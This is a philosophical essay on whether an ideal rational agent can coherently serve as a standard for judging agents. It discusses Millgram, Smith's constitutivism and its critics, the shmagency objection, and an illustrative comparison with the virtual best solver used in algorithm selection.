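# Is an ideal rational agent a coherent standard for judging agents?

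## Agents, architectures and the idea of a perfect match

In the philosophy of action and the theory of rational choice, an ideal agent is one that fully has whatever makes something an agent. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have often described such an agent and then judged real people, animals and machines by how far they fall short of it. Must someone have a perfect agent in mind to say that an agent succeeded or performed badly?

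Some judgements plainly don't require an ideal. The economist Amartya Sen (2008) argued this about societies in *The Idea of Justice*, but his examples apply more widely. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dali with no notion of a perfect picture, and knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain does not help to decide whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is higher. We can also judge that a woman is a better driver than her brother without imagining a perfect driver. "She drove badly" is a harder case because it may mean that she drove worse than most people do, worse than she usually does, or worse than it was possible to drive on that road that night. Only the last reading involves something like a perfect driver. One way to make that reading exact is to imagine an ideally polymorphic agent, which takes on the architecture best suited to each environment.

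### Agents and their circumstances

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by defining an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. The philosopher Elijah Millgram's *Bounded Agency* (2019) uses a narrower sense, in which an agent is a system that perceives, acts and keeps to a course of action despite disturbance. If Millgram kicks a ball across a car park towards his car, a gust of wind, a group of children or a distracted driver may stop it. If he walks across instead, he allows for the wind, goes round the children and catches the driver's eye. He calls the capacity to keep to a course of action determination, and what the agent carries through its mission. Good reasons to do something else can also be disturbances. A friend of his wants one day a week free of tasks, and has to hold out against an injured colleague's class, a crashed hard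 drive and anything else with a claim on that day.

A mission need not have an endpoint. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero gives the examples of a leisurely stroll, in which every step is a success, and staying healthy, which is never finished. He also distinguishes what merely happens from what someone or something does, and applies standards of success only to doings, so a landslide can neither succeed nor fail.

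An agent's architecture is the internal organisation that determines what it does. Three cooks with the same mission, to keep a household fed, can have different architectures. The first follows a plan, writing the week's menus on Sunday and shopping from the list. The second pursues a goal, working out the steps that lead to a particular dinner and stopping when it is on the table. The third responds to feedback, doing more of what went well lately and less of what went badly. Their environment is the physical and social circumstances in which they cook, such as the shops, the wages and the neighbours.

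A performance measure is a rule that gives a score to what an agent brings about in an environment, such as the number of evenings in ten on which the household gets a proper dinner. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, place the measure outside the agent. It states the problem that the designer has to solve, and the agent itself need not contain any representation of it. (They use "architecture" for the machine that runs an agent's program, which is a different thing from the internal organisation of the three cooks.)

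When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists score an option by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the fish market has good fish seven days in ten, good fish is worth 10 and a wasted trip is worth nothing. The trip has an expected utility of 7, so it is better than going to a corner shop that always has something worth 6. A benchmark is a standard against which people measure agents, whether or not any agent could meet it, just as a timetable is a standard for trains even if no train has ever kept to it.

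### The perfect match in numbers

Write $V(a, e)$ for the score of architecture $a$ in environment $e$. In each environment the ideally polymorphic agent uses the architecture with the highest score there:

$$a^*(e) = \arg\max_a V(a, e)$$

The numbers in the table below are invented and can be read as dinners in ten evenings, but the pattern behind them follows Millgram. Planning works in a society where other people's plans form a steady background to one's own, a point he credits to the philosopher Candace Vogler. It breaks down in a failed state, or for someone so poor that every small expense upsets the schedule. A feedback-driven agent can pick up new goals when the old ones lose their point, so it carries on in some places where agents that run purely on plans or goals stall. But it does more of whatever feels good, so a substance that acts directly on that feeling, such as nicotine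 or heroin, can take over its behaviour. The other two kinds of agent don't have this weakness.

| Architecture | Stable | Chaotic | Addictive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6.00 |
| Goal-driven | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.33 |
| Feedback-driven | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4.67 |
| Perfect match | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.33 |

With the three environments treated as equally likely, the goal-driven architecture has the highest average of any single architecture, 6.33, although it scores highest in only one environment. The perfect match is planning in the stable environment, following feedback in the chaotic one and pursuing goals in the addictive one, which averages 8.33. The goal-driven architecture averages 2 less than the perfect match, or two fewer dinners in ten evenings.

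If the environments have unequal probabilities $p(e)$, the two quantities are

$$\text{best single} = \max_a \sum_e p(e)\,V(a, e), \qquad \text{perfect match} = \sum_e p(e)\,\max_a V(a, e).$$

Russell and Subramanian use the same weighted sum for the value of an agent over a set of environments. The perfect match can never score below the best single architecture, because it takes the highest entry in each column. The two are equal only when one architecture is at least as good as every other in each environment with a nonzero probability. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the weights. If the stable environment has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the planner becomes the best single architecture with 8.1, the perfect match scores 8.8, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.7. The shortfall also depends on which environments are included as columns. Millgram mentions a social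 climber of the ancien régime who cares only about his standing among the nobility, which a revolution then abolishes. Adding a column for circumstances like his would lower the goal-driven architecture's average.

Computer scientists do this calculation routinely. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) explains that for most hard computational problems no single algorithm is best on every instance, so researchers build selectors that examine an instance and choose an algorithm for it. The hypothetical selector that always chooses correctly is called the "virtual best solver", and the algorithm with the best overall record is the "single best solver". *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for this research, defines the two as maximisations of the same form as those above. The gap between them is the shortfall, and researchers measure a real selector by the fraction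 of that gap it closes. In the invented table, an agent that averaged 7.33 would have closed half. Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors for combinatorial problems close between 25% and 96% of the gap.

The measure is still in use. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) applies it to the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Its instance-by-instance average leaves out cases where the single best solver is already as good as the virtual one, because the measure divides by the gap between them, which is then zero. The addictive column is such a case, since the goal-driven agent already scores 8 there.

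The virtual best solver, the computer scientists' benchmark, makes its choices "without any overhead", as *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) puts it, so its score doesn't count the effort of finding out which instance it faces. The perfect match in the table likewise doesn't count the effort of recognising the environment or of turning from a planner into something else. Whether the figure of 8.33 makes sense is therefore a separate question from whether anyone could do the matching. The virtual best solver also chooses from a list that somebody has already drawn up. An agent that was ideal in every environment would have no such list, and Millgram expects that it would need indefinitely many architectures.

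### What has to stay fixed

The figure of 8.33 makes sense only if the mission and its score stay the same while the architecture changes. If the planner were scored on completed menus and the feedback-driven cook on contented faces, the 9 and the 8 would be on different scales, and the bottom row would be adding numbers that don't measure the same thing. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem because their designer fixes the measure from outside. Games avoid it too. In *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, Millgram (2023) points out that a chess player cannot propose, halfway through, that weakening the king's armies should be enough instead of checkmate. He thinks that outside games, much of agency is working out what matters, though he grants that this is controversial. If he is right, an agent that changes its architecture may lose track of what it was trying to do. His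 objection to the ideally polymorphic agent is that nobody understands how its mission would survive such changes.

Each environment must also have a best architecture. With three rows and a number in every cell, there always is one, and a tie does no harm because the tied architectures have the same score. But Sen notes that comparing options in pairs is sure to lead to a best option only if the ranking is well-ordered, for instance if it is over a finite set and is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z). A best architecture is therefore not guaranteed if nobody can fill in some of the cells or if there are infinitely many rows.

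The most easily overlooked assumption is that the environments heading the columns can be described without saying which architecture enters them. Suppose a shopkeeper learns which customers come every Monday with a list, and raises his prices on Mondays. Whether his street is a stable environment then depends on who shops there. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies a formal version of this problem, in which rewards or the course of events depend directly on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The paper cites a result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn by estimating the value of their actions may never settle on the best policy in such environments. Vogler's observation about planning suggests a similar problem on a larger scale. If a society is orderly because most people in it plan, one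 cook can change architecture without changing the environment, but the environment would change if the whole population did the same.

An observer also has some freedom in choosing where the agent stops and the environment starts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The planner's list on the refrigerator door can also be counted either way, and moving it across the line changes both the row and the column. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a deeper worry, that the best current theories of rational agency place the agent outside its environment, connected to it by fixed channels, while a real agent is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts. The addictive column already strains this assumption, because a drug acts on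 the signal that steers the feedback-driven agent, and in an agent without such a signal it has nothing of that kind to act on. The table still works because the column can be described neutrally, as a street with a bar on every corner, though that description took some care to find.

### Defining, measuring and guiding

People put ideal agents to three different uses, and an argument against one of them can leave the others untouched.

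Some use an ideal to define agency. Millgram reports that recent philosophers have tried to characterise something that is "always and one-hundred-percent an agent", by its full commitment to its actions, say, or its knowledge of what it is doing, and that they then explain ordinary, half-hearted agency as a defective form of this. A definition can also do without an ideal. Abel and colleagues start from a list of conditions, due largely to Barandiaran and colleagues: a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it takes in, in pursuit of that goal. A thermostat passes or fails, and no perfect thermostat comes into it. (Their own conclusion is that the verdict depends on the observer's choices, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for one whose goal is 20 degrees.)

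Measuring agents is a different task. A cook who serves two dinners out of ten may be fully an agent but unlucky in their environment. The two uses coincide only if the score measures determination itself. In that case, a planner in a failed state is less of an agent there, which is close to how Millgram describes it.

Even for measuring, the perfect match is less useful than one might expect. Anyone can rank the three architectures by their averages without the bottom row. The bottom row shows how much room for improvement is left, and that figure needs a single scale. Sen stresses that departures from an ideal come in different kinds, and that knowing the ideal does not tell anyone how to weigh them. One cook feeds the household every night at ruinous expense, while another feeds it cheaply but misses a dinner a week. The perfect cook would neither overspend nor miss a dinner, but knowing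 this does not settle which of the two is nearer to perfection. In the table, the performance measure already fixes how different failings are weighed, so the shortfall of 2 depends as much on the choice of measure as on the ideal.

Guidance demands the most of a standard, because the agent has to be able to act on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories that set a standard for how an agent ought to act or think from theories that aim to give recommendations, and notes that both kinds make assumptions about what the agent can do. "Use the architecture that scores highest where you are" is poor advice to a cook who cannot tell a bad week from the start of a famine. Expected utility has the same problem. Finding the option with the highest expected utility typically requires calculating it for every option, so someone with a deadline may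 do better to satisfice, which means setting a threshold for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. An observer could still use expected utility afterwards to judge how well the threshold worked. Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that engineers could meet, so they replaced perfect rationality with bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments.

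## The case for ideal agency as the standard of success

Bounded optimality lowers the standard to what a given machine can do. Defenders of ideal agency keep the higher standard because they think it comes with being an agent at all. Philosophers call this view constitutivism, and *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas, 2018) introduces it with chess. A player has a reason to take a queen if doing so would bring checkmate closer. She needs no separate argument that checkmate matters, because without that aim she would only be moving pieces around. If action itself had such an aim, some reasons would apply to every agent, whatever else it wanted.

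### Agents as a kind with a function

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, the philosopher Michael Smith (2013) starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's notion of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind of thing whose nature determines what a good member of it is like. Toasters warm and brown bread, so a good toaster does this without burning it. Burglars make a living by breaking into buildings and stealing, so a good burglar does this reliably without getting caught, though calling the burglar "good" in this sense implies no moral approval. Pebbles, smudges and clouds are not goodness-fixing kinds, because no pebble is better at being a pebble than another, and the same is true of smudges and clouds.

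Smith argues that "agent" is a goodness-fixing kind too. He relies on an account of action, going back to David Hume, on which someone acts when a final desire (a desire for something for its own sake) and a belief about how to get it combine to move her body. An agent therefore has the capacity to realise its final desires in the light of its beliefs, and it can do this well or badly. Because false beliefs spoil the attempt, a good agent also needs knowledge. The ideal agent fully and robustly has and exercises the capacities to know its world and to realise its final desires in it. Smith ranks other agents by how close they come to this ideal. His ideal agent resembles Millgram's agent, but has final desires instead of a mission.

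People can rank toasters, or Sen's pictures, without imagining a perfect one. Smith needs an ideal agent because he uses it to work out what is good for less-than-ideal agents. On his theory of value, an outcome is good relative to a person if her ideal counterpart, the same person with both capacities at their maximum, would desire it for its own sake. If the ideal were incoherent, he would lose his account of what people have reason to do, as well as a way of measuring them.

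### What every ideal agent would want

Hume held that no final desire is irrational in itself. If he was right, idealising someone leaves her final desires as they were. Smith finds this alarming. He gives the example of a man who wants to have fun even when the fun consists in torturing a baby. The man's ideal counterpart would want the same, so the torture could be good relative to him. To avoid this conclusion, Smith tries to show that Hume's ideal agent is internally inconsistent.

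Suppose a mother wants, for its own sake, to believe that her son is honest. An ideal agent realises her desires robustly, meaning across a wide range of possible circumstances, so the mother's ideal counterpart would believe that her son is honest whether he is honest or a thief. But she would also robustly exercise the capacity to know her world, so she would believe it only if it is true. If he is a thief, she would have to both believe it and not believe it. Hume allows people to desire anything for its own sake, so he cannot rule out the mother's desire.

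Hume's defenders can reasonably reply that the two capacities should be scored separately, and accept that a higher score on one sometimes means a lower score on the other. Smith calls this their most plausible response, but he would accept it only if no other account gave the ideal agent a less divided mind. His own account adds a desire not to interfere with one's own capacity to know, strong enough to override desires like the mother's. Her ideal counterpart would still want to think well of her son but would leave herself free to follow the evidence. Smith can think of no other mental state that would remove the conflict equally well, and concludes that every ideal agent has this desire.

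This is an inference to the best explanation, and it works only if coherence is part of what makes an agent ideal. It also puts knowledge ahead of satisfying desires when the two conflict. If the son is a thief, the mother's wish goes unfulfilled, and Hume's defenders may ask why her desire should give way rather than her knowledge. Smith points out that an agent without knowledge could hardly realise her desires at all. This is a good defence of knowledge in general, but a weaker one when the conflict is over a single comforting belief on which nothing else depends.

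Smith then extends the argument to an agent's future. He thinks that someone who wants to believe something next year, whether or not it is true, falls as far short of the ideal as someone who wants to believe it now on the same terms, since both would have to obstruct their own knowledge to get what they want. Someone who lays traps to frustrate whatever she may come to want later also falls short. An ideal agent therefore wants to avoid interfering with her future capacities, and to do what she can now to make sure she still has them.

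The step from oneself to other people is the most contested. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, gives two of Smith's reasons for it. First, an agent relies on other people not to interfere with her capacities, much as she relies on her own past self, so it would be arbitrary for ideal agents to protect their own capacities and not other people's. Second, the reasons for maintaining a capacity would remain even if the agent changed so much while using it that she became a different person. Every ideal agent would therefore want to help everyone have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Since everyone's ideal counterpart has both desires, everyone, including the man who enjoys torture, has reason to help and not to interfere.

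Among ordinary people these requirements can conflict. If a friend decides to take a drug that may damage his mind, stopping him interferes with his choice, but letting him take it fails to protect capacities he will need later. Davis argues that non-interference should take priority. He also observes that an ideal agent with obligations she couldn't jointly meet would have a less coherent mind, which is the fault Smith found in Hume's ideal.

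### Smith's present view

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives up an argument from his 1994 book, *The Moral Problem*, that ideal reasoners would all converge on the same final desires. He now says that two excellent philosophers might reason with great care and still end up with different views, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Nobody could tell which had started from credible premises without already knowing what is good. He therefore relies on the nature of agency instead.

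Smith counts infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents, because desires and beliefs about means explain what they do. He ranks agents mainly by their sensitivity to normative reasons, the considerations that justify an action. Smith thinks that sharks have no such reasons, because they can't grasp that they might be open to criticism. The best agents have a maximal capacity to do what they have reason to do, and would exercise it in any circumstance that offers a reason, including those they never meet. They are, in a sense, "prepared for every contingency". Others fall short because they have fewer skills, know less or choose poor means, and even an agent who gets everything right falls short if luck played a part.

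The definition looks circular because Smith also explains reasons through the desires of ideal agents. He avoids this problem by comparing whole theories of reasons, each with its own account of the ideal agent. He prefers theories that posit less and whose ideal agents more robustly do what they have reason to do.

Smith uses this test to compare his own ideal agent with an improved version of Hume's. The improved agent has self-control, which could be as simple as a disposition to pinch himself when his desires are out of line, if the pain brings them back. Smith argues that this agent's success is still fragile, because what he now wants for next year may conflict with what he will want then, and other people may get in his way. A Humean can stipulate that the agent's desires harmonise over time, and that other agents share his aims, are too weak to stop him, or live out of reach. But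 if any of these conditions failed, he might not succeed.

Smith's ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, and they live among other ideal agents. Suppose one of their neighbours lost the desire not to interfere. On Smith's theory, he would be open to criticism unless he used self-control to leave the others alone. On Hume's theory, nothing would be wrong with his desires, so he would have nothing to correct through self-control. Smith concludes that his ideal is more robust than Hume's, though he leaves the claim that it is the best possible ideal for another occasion.

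The comparison seems sound for worlds close to the ideal one, but the result is less clear for worlds further away. These agents' robustness depends partly on having good people around them. If one of them had to live among people with little self-control, he might do no better than a Humean strong enough to dominate his neighbours.

The ideal agent, however, serves as an advisor rather than a model to copy. Smith imagines a man who cares only about pleasure and would get more of it in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate. His ideal counterpart would eat the apple. But the man could resist the chocolate only by a painful effort, and if the pain were great enough, his ideal counterpart would want him to eat the chocolate. Treating the ideal agent as an advisor partly answers the complaint that an ideal is useless for guidance, though the man still has to work out what the advice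 would be using only his own knowledge.

### Other accounts of full agency

Other constitutivists begin with different accounts of action and arrive at different ideals. Katsafanas surveys several of them, including his own. David Velleman holds that action aims at self-understanding. He begins with the fact that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. He explains this by a desire to know what one is doing, which draws people towards actions they would understand. Someone who wants coffee would understand going to the kitchen and filling a cup, but not going there and pouring the pot down the sink.

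Christine Korsgaard holds that a movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a unified whole, so a person constitutes herself by acting well. Different principles of choice, such as following her strongest desire or doing the honourable thing, unify her to different degrees. Korsgaard argues that only Kant's Categorical Imperative, the demand to act on principles that one could will as universal laws, unifies her fully.

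Katsafanas argues that action has two aims. The first is to be active in what one does, which means approving of one's action in a way that would last even if one learned all of one's motives. The second, which he takes from Nietzsche, is to meet resistance and overcome it. For instance, he wants to finish his chapter and also to have difficulties to overcome in writing it.

An agent can meet one of these ideals and fail another. Suppose a burglar robs only the easiest houses and understands perfectly well why he steals. He does well by Velleman's standard but badly by Korsgaard's, assuming that he could not will his principle as a universal law, and badly by Smith's, because he lacks the desire not to interfere. If he moved on to well-guarded banks, he would come closer to Katsafanas's second aim but no closer to Korsgaard's or Smith's ideal.

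Katsafanas reports that Korsgaard hopes to derive the core of Enlightenment morality, while Velleman expects only norms that favour morality without guaranteeing it. He also explains that an ambitious result should arouse suspicion, because the more an account builds into its definition of action, the less impressive it is to derive norms from it. If driving meant operating a vehicle according to the traffic laws, for example, every driver would have a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition already contained the rule.

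This disagreement weakens the comparison with toasters, because nobody disputes what a toaster is for. Constitutivists can reply that one of them is right about the function and the others are wrong. But anyone who claims this has to establish an account of action first, and until then "the ideal agent" doesn't pick out a single standard.

### Bukoski's objections and Lindeman's defence

Michael Bukoski published a long critique of Smith in 2016. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman answers several of his objections, although she isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

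Bukoski accuses Smith of using "ideal" in two senses. An agent can be an excellent member of its kind, as a perfect burglar is, or it can be fully rational, so that its desires determine what people have reason to do. Smith derives the desires to help and not to interfere for excellent agents, but his theory of reasons concerns fully rational ones. Lindeman tries to connect the two senses by appealing to luck. Smith requires a person's fully rational counterpart to have all the relevant true beliefs, because an ignorant person who desires the right things is just lucky. Lindeman argues that someone with no desire to protect her own thinking is also lucky if her beliefs about what is desirable are true, since she could easily have corrupted them, so a fully rational agent would have that desire too. This reply is convincing for desires that protect one's own judgement. Whether it also supports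 a desire to help strangers depends on Smith's step from oneself to others.

Smith assumes that an ideal agent has whatever it takes to remain ideal, as far as this is under its control. Another objection is that things with a function don't generally have to preserve themselves. A good missile, for example, destroys itself when it reaches its target. Lindeman answers that any capacity must last until its contribution is complete, so even the missile's guidance system has to work until impact. She argues that the contribution of an agent's capacities is never complete, because realising one's final desires is like spending time with friends, which people can stop doing but can't finish, and unlike telling a joke, which is over after the punchline.

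Lindeman's answer suits the desires she mentions, such as caring for one's family or staying healthy, and it recalls Ferrero's stroll. It is less suited to a woman who wants above all to free one particular prisoner, and is willing to ruin her health and judgement to do it. Lindeman could reply that a human agent's function is to realise whatever final desires she has, and that the woman may acquire new ones. But if she never does, her capacities will have fulfilled their function once the prisoner is free, much as the missile's do on impact.

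Bukoski's third objection is that Smith treats other people as relevantly similar to one's own future self. Other people are not oneself, and anyone who assumes that this difference doesn't matter may already be assuming moral impartiality. According to Lindeman, Smith needs only the fact of dependence. An ideal agent must have whatever she might need to remain ideal. Because she might come to depend on anyone and can't foresee whom, an impartial desire to help and not to interfere equips her better than a desire that covers only herself.

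This is ingenious, but an agent who has to prepare for every possible friend presumably has to prepare for every possible enemy too. As Lindeman acknowledges in a note, a person whom the agent helps may later use his capacities to hinder her, and Smith has to explain why helping him doesn't count as undermining herself.

Smith also considers a worry about vagueness, which he links to Bukoski's critique. His argument yields reasons to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do as one likes, but it leaves their relative weights largely unspecified. This doesn't trouble Smith, since people can agree on social rules that make the reasons more definite, or do more philosophy. But the weights matter a good deal for ranking agents, because of Sen's point about departures of different kinds. Without them, nothing determines whether someone who helps but also interferes is closer to the ideal than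 someone who does neither.

### Does a ranking need a pass mark?

A ranking puts things of one kind in order, so something has to determine which things belong to the kind. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, finds that many constitutivists make belonging depend on a minimum of goodness. Korsgaard suggests that an encyclopaedia can become so out of date that it is no longer an encyclopaedia, and that a house with enough cracks becomes a heap of bricks. On Lindeman's reading, Velleman also sets a threshold, because he counts behaviour as action only if the agent has some understanding of what she is doing. Such a threshold seems to explain why anyone should care about the standard, since agents who fall too far below the standard stop being agents.

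Lindeman argues that whether something belongs to a kind is separate from how good it is as a member of that kind. Nobody becomes a spouse by being good at it, and a terrible spouse remains one until death or divorce. The example of a house seems to support Korsgaard only because very bad houses tend to fall down. Lindeman imagines a house on the point of collapse that gets slightly worse just as a passing witch raises a wind that holds it up. Most people would still call it a house. She adds that a minimum standard for membership would defeat its own purpose. If a building stopped being a house once it leaked too much, the requirement to keep the rain out would cease to apply just when the building violated it.

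A ranking of agents therefore needs a criterion for what counts as an agent, but it doesn't need a minimum standard of performance. Lindeman proposes basing this criterion on proper functions, which a thing has because of what it is. Some philosophers of biology explain these functions by the thing's history. A thing can then have a function that it performs very badly or not at all. Smith's condition is that a creature's desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them explain its behaviour. This comes close to a minimum standard of performance, since the capacities that make a creature an agent also raise its rank.

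### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch's objection applies to all of these theories. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, presents it through shmess, a game very like chess but with slightly different rules. Someone choosing between the two games needs a reason to follow the rules of chess. Likewise, a "shmagent" is very like an agent but lacks the features from which constitutivists derive their norms. Enoch asks why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent. If people can avoid having those features, they can avoid the norms too, and constitutivists have not explained why the norms bind them. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, puts Enoch's point more generally, saying that whatever agency turns out to be, constitutivists can't get authoritative norms from it without bringing in something from outside.

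The main reply is that anyone who asks why she should be an agent is already acting as one. Leffler credits the best-known form of this reply to Ferrero. A person can give up chess for another activity, but whatever she does instead still exercises agency, and so does thinking about whether to give up agency. She can still ask, as an agent, whether she ought to remain one, and constitutivists can try to answer that like any other question about reasons.

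Enoch still objects that people's inability to avoid doing something doesn't show that they should do it. He adds that the sceptic merely stands for a gap in the theory, and isn't meant to be a real person who could be caught in an inconsistency. Evan Tiffany argues that the agency people can't escape is too thin to support the norms that constitutivists want. Leffler replies that this begs the question, because constitutivists claim that there is only one relevant sort of agency and that it is rich. He then raises his own objection, about shmagents sophisticated enough to have practical reasons without being agents.

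The disagreement among constitutivists gives Tiffany's point some force. A person can ask why she should be an agent without having Korsgaard's perfect unity or any desire for difficulty. If one of the rich accounts is right, each of its rivals has described something close to a shmagent. Ferrero's reply shows that people can't reason their way out of agency, but it doesn't show which of these ideals they have committed themselves to.

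Enoch's objection challenges the claim that people have a reason to come closer to the ideal more than it challenges the use of the ideal as a benchmark. One can tell a good burglar from a bad one without caring about burglary, and a shmagent could accept that it scores low as an agent without minding. The objection leaves open whether the ideal is coherent enough to measure people by.

### How wide a range of environments?

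Whether the standard is coherent depends heavily on what "robustly" means. In 2013 Smith required success across a wide range of possible circumstances, including those in which the agent's final desires or the facts are different. His 2024 ideal covers every circumstance in which there is a reason to act.

Write $R(a)$ for the set of circumstances in which agent $a$ succeeds. One agent is clearly more robust than another if it succeeds wherever the other does and somewhere else besides:

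$$R(b) \subsetneq R(a).$$

In the invented table of cooks, let success mean six or more dinners in ten. The planner succeeds in the stable and addictive environments, and the feedback-driven cook only in the chaotic one. Neither succeeds everywhere the other does, so which cook is more robust depends on how much weight each environment gets. An agent that succeeded in every environment, as only the perfect match does in the table, would rank first under any weighting, which is an advantage of a demanding ideal.

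A narrower range would be easier to satisfy, but it would support fewer of Smith's conclusions. The mother's conflict would remain, because people often want to believe things that are false. Concern for strangers would be harder to derive, because Lindeman's defence of it relies on an agent preparing to depend on people she will almost certainly never need.

If the standard covers the full range of circumstances, it is hard to understand how an agent could succeed in all of them. Smith describes ideal agents by their capacities and says little about their architecture. He says that the mechanisms of self-control are an empirical matter and may differ between people, or within one person at different times. His view is therefore compatible with a single architecture that copes with everything, if one is possible, and also with the ideally polymorphic agent, which Millgram thinks nobody understands.

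## The case against any ideal agent

Millgram thinks that nobody understands what an agent who succeeds everywhere would be like, and that philosophers should stop trying to describe one, as he thinks Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas have done. In outline, his argument goes like this:

1. An agent has determination.
2. What supports determination in one environment can defeat it in another, and this is true of architectures as well as of money or good health.
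3. An agent that stayed determined in every environment would therefore sometimes have to change its architecture.
4. An agent stays on its mission because it has a stake in it, meaning that something makes the mission matter to the agent. This stake depends on features of its architecture.
5. When a change of architecture removes those features, nobody has a general account of how the agent's stake could stay the same.
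6. So nobody has a coherent conception of an agent that stays determined in every environment, which is what an ideal agent would have to be.

He then draws a conclusion about method, that we shouldn't use an ideal we don't understand to explain the agents we meet.

### Why no architecture works everywhere

The extreme case of determination is Nietzsche's "sovereign individual", who keeps his word whatever happens. Millgram describes him as someone who would carry on through an earthquake and turn down an offer that nobody else could refuse. Real agents need resources to keep to their plans, and a resource that helps in one place often hinders in another. Honesty helps officials in an open, well-run institution, because temptation and scandal don't distract them. But where colleagues do their jobs only in return for favours, an official who refuses to trade favours gets nothing done. Money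 removes obstacles in some places, while in others managing it takes so much effort that the owner never gets round to her plans. Physical fitness helps characters in adventure films survive to the end, but under mass conscription it gets people sent to the trenches while the sickly remain civilians.

Architectures have the same limitation. Millgram expects the social climber of the ancien régime to become apathetic or flail about after the revolution. The climber may be as clever and energetic as before, but only his desires can start him acting, and his one desire no longer applies to anything. A peasant who has only ever acted out of hunger would have the same trouble in a society with plenty of food.

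The planner comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes agents that adopt a plan and stick to it unless special circumstances make them reconsider. Though this design seems meant to make agents determined, it can leave them constantly reconsidering when their circumstances are unstable. Suppose a woman in a failed state plans to open a pharmacy. The currency collapses while she is saving for the lease, and the ministry that issued her licence ceases to exist. Special circumstances come up every week, so she spends her time reconsidering. Poverty can do the same to a planner in a rich country. In *Trapped in the Present* (2024), the philosopher Jennifer Morton builds her account of poverty around a similar idea, arguing that being poor essentially involves living in a context that systemically undermines a reasonable person's ability to act for her future.

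The feedback-driven agent who becomes addicted to heroin and ends up caring about nothing else is harder to classify. He can overcome many obstacles to get his next dose, so in one sense he has plenty of determination. He counts as a failure only if we judge him by the mission he had before his addiction.

These examples make it plausible that every familiar architecture fails somewhere, but they don't prove that every possible one does. Someone might hope for a single policy so general that it covers any circumstances. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, gives several arguments against this. Even if there is a good policy $p$ for each circumstance $c$, it doesn't follow that one policy is good in all of them, just as every lock can have a key without there being a key that opens every lock:

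$$\forall c\,\exists p\;\text{Good}(p,c)\;\not\Rightarrow\;\exists p\,\forall c\;\text{Good}(p,c).$$

He also points out that artificial intelligence researchers looked for an all-purpose set of rules in the 1980s and gave up. People in a specialised occupation need its vocabulary to state their policies, and everyone is an outsider to most occupations, so nobody could understand a policy that covered every occupation.

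These are good arguments against a fixed set of rules, but they are less effective against an architecture that learns, or one that combines plans with feedback and switches between them. Millgram accepts that people sometimes have a policy for switching. An employee can follow one policy at work and another at home, and switch during the commute. But this works because the home and the office stay where they are. An agent that had to be ready for anything would need a rule for switching in places nobody has imagined yet.

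A defender of ideal agency could also deny that the ideal agent has to be determined in every environment. Millgram claims only that an ideal agent would have to change its architecture if it stayed on course everywhere. Velleman's ideal agent understands what he is doing, and he could presumably understand it perfectly well until a revolution put an end to it. Smith can't restrict the range of environments in this way, because his best agents would do what they have reason to do in any circumstance. But his ideal agent would realise whatever final desires she had in each circumstance, so most of her missions don't have to persist from one circumstance to the next. The exceptions are the desires to help and not to interfere, which every ideal agent has on his theory. Smith would have to explain how those desires persist while the rest of the agent changes.

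### What makes a mission matter

A goal-driven agent keeps going because he wants what he is aiming at, so he turns down a friend's offer of an easier life. Suppose he becomes a feedback-driven agent, who keeps a goal only while pursuing it goes well. Millgram asks what would then hold him to his old mission. His old goal can't, because he may no longer have it.

His main example is based on the title character of Woody Allen's mock documentary *Zelig*, a man who changes himself to fit in wherever he goes. In the example, Zelig first lives in a society that discriminates against people like him. He passes as one of the majority out of fear, which is a good motive there because it keeps him alert to anything that might give him away. He then moves to a newly founded kibbutz, a collective settlement whose members are enthusiastic about building a new way of life. A frightened man who imitates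 enthusiasm doesn't really fit in there, so Zelig has to lose his fear and come to share their ideal.

An observer could describe his mission as "fitting in" throughout, but fitting in used to matter to him as protection, and now it matters as part of a cause he believes in. Millgram asks how this can be the same stake and, if it isn't, whether it is still the same mission. He claims only that we have no general way to tell. A critic could reply that people often continue with a mission for new reasons.

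Desires, plans and feedback are among the things that keep an agent on course. Millgram compares them to the governors that controlled steam engines. He expects that an agent able to function anywhere would need indefinitely many kinds of governor, including some for circumstances nobody has thought of yet. We don't know what those governors would be or how they would work, so we can't say how the agent would stay on its mission while switching from one to another.

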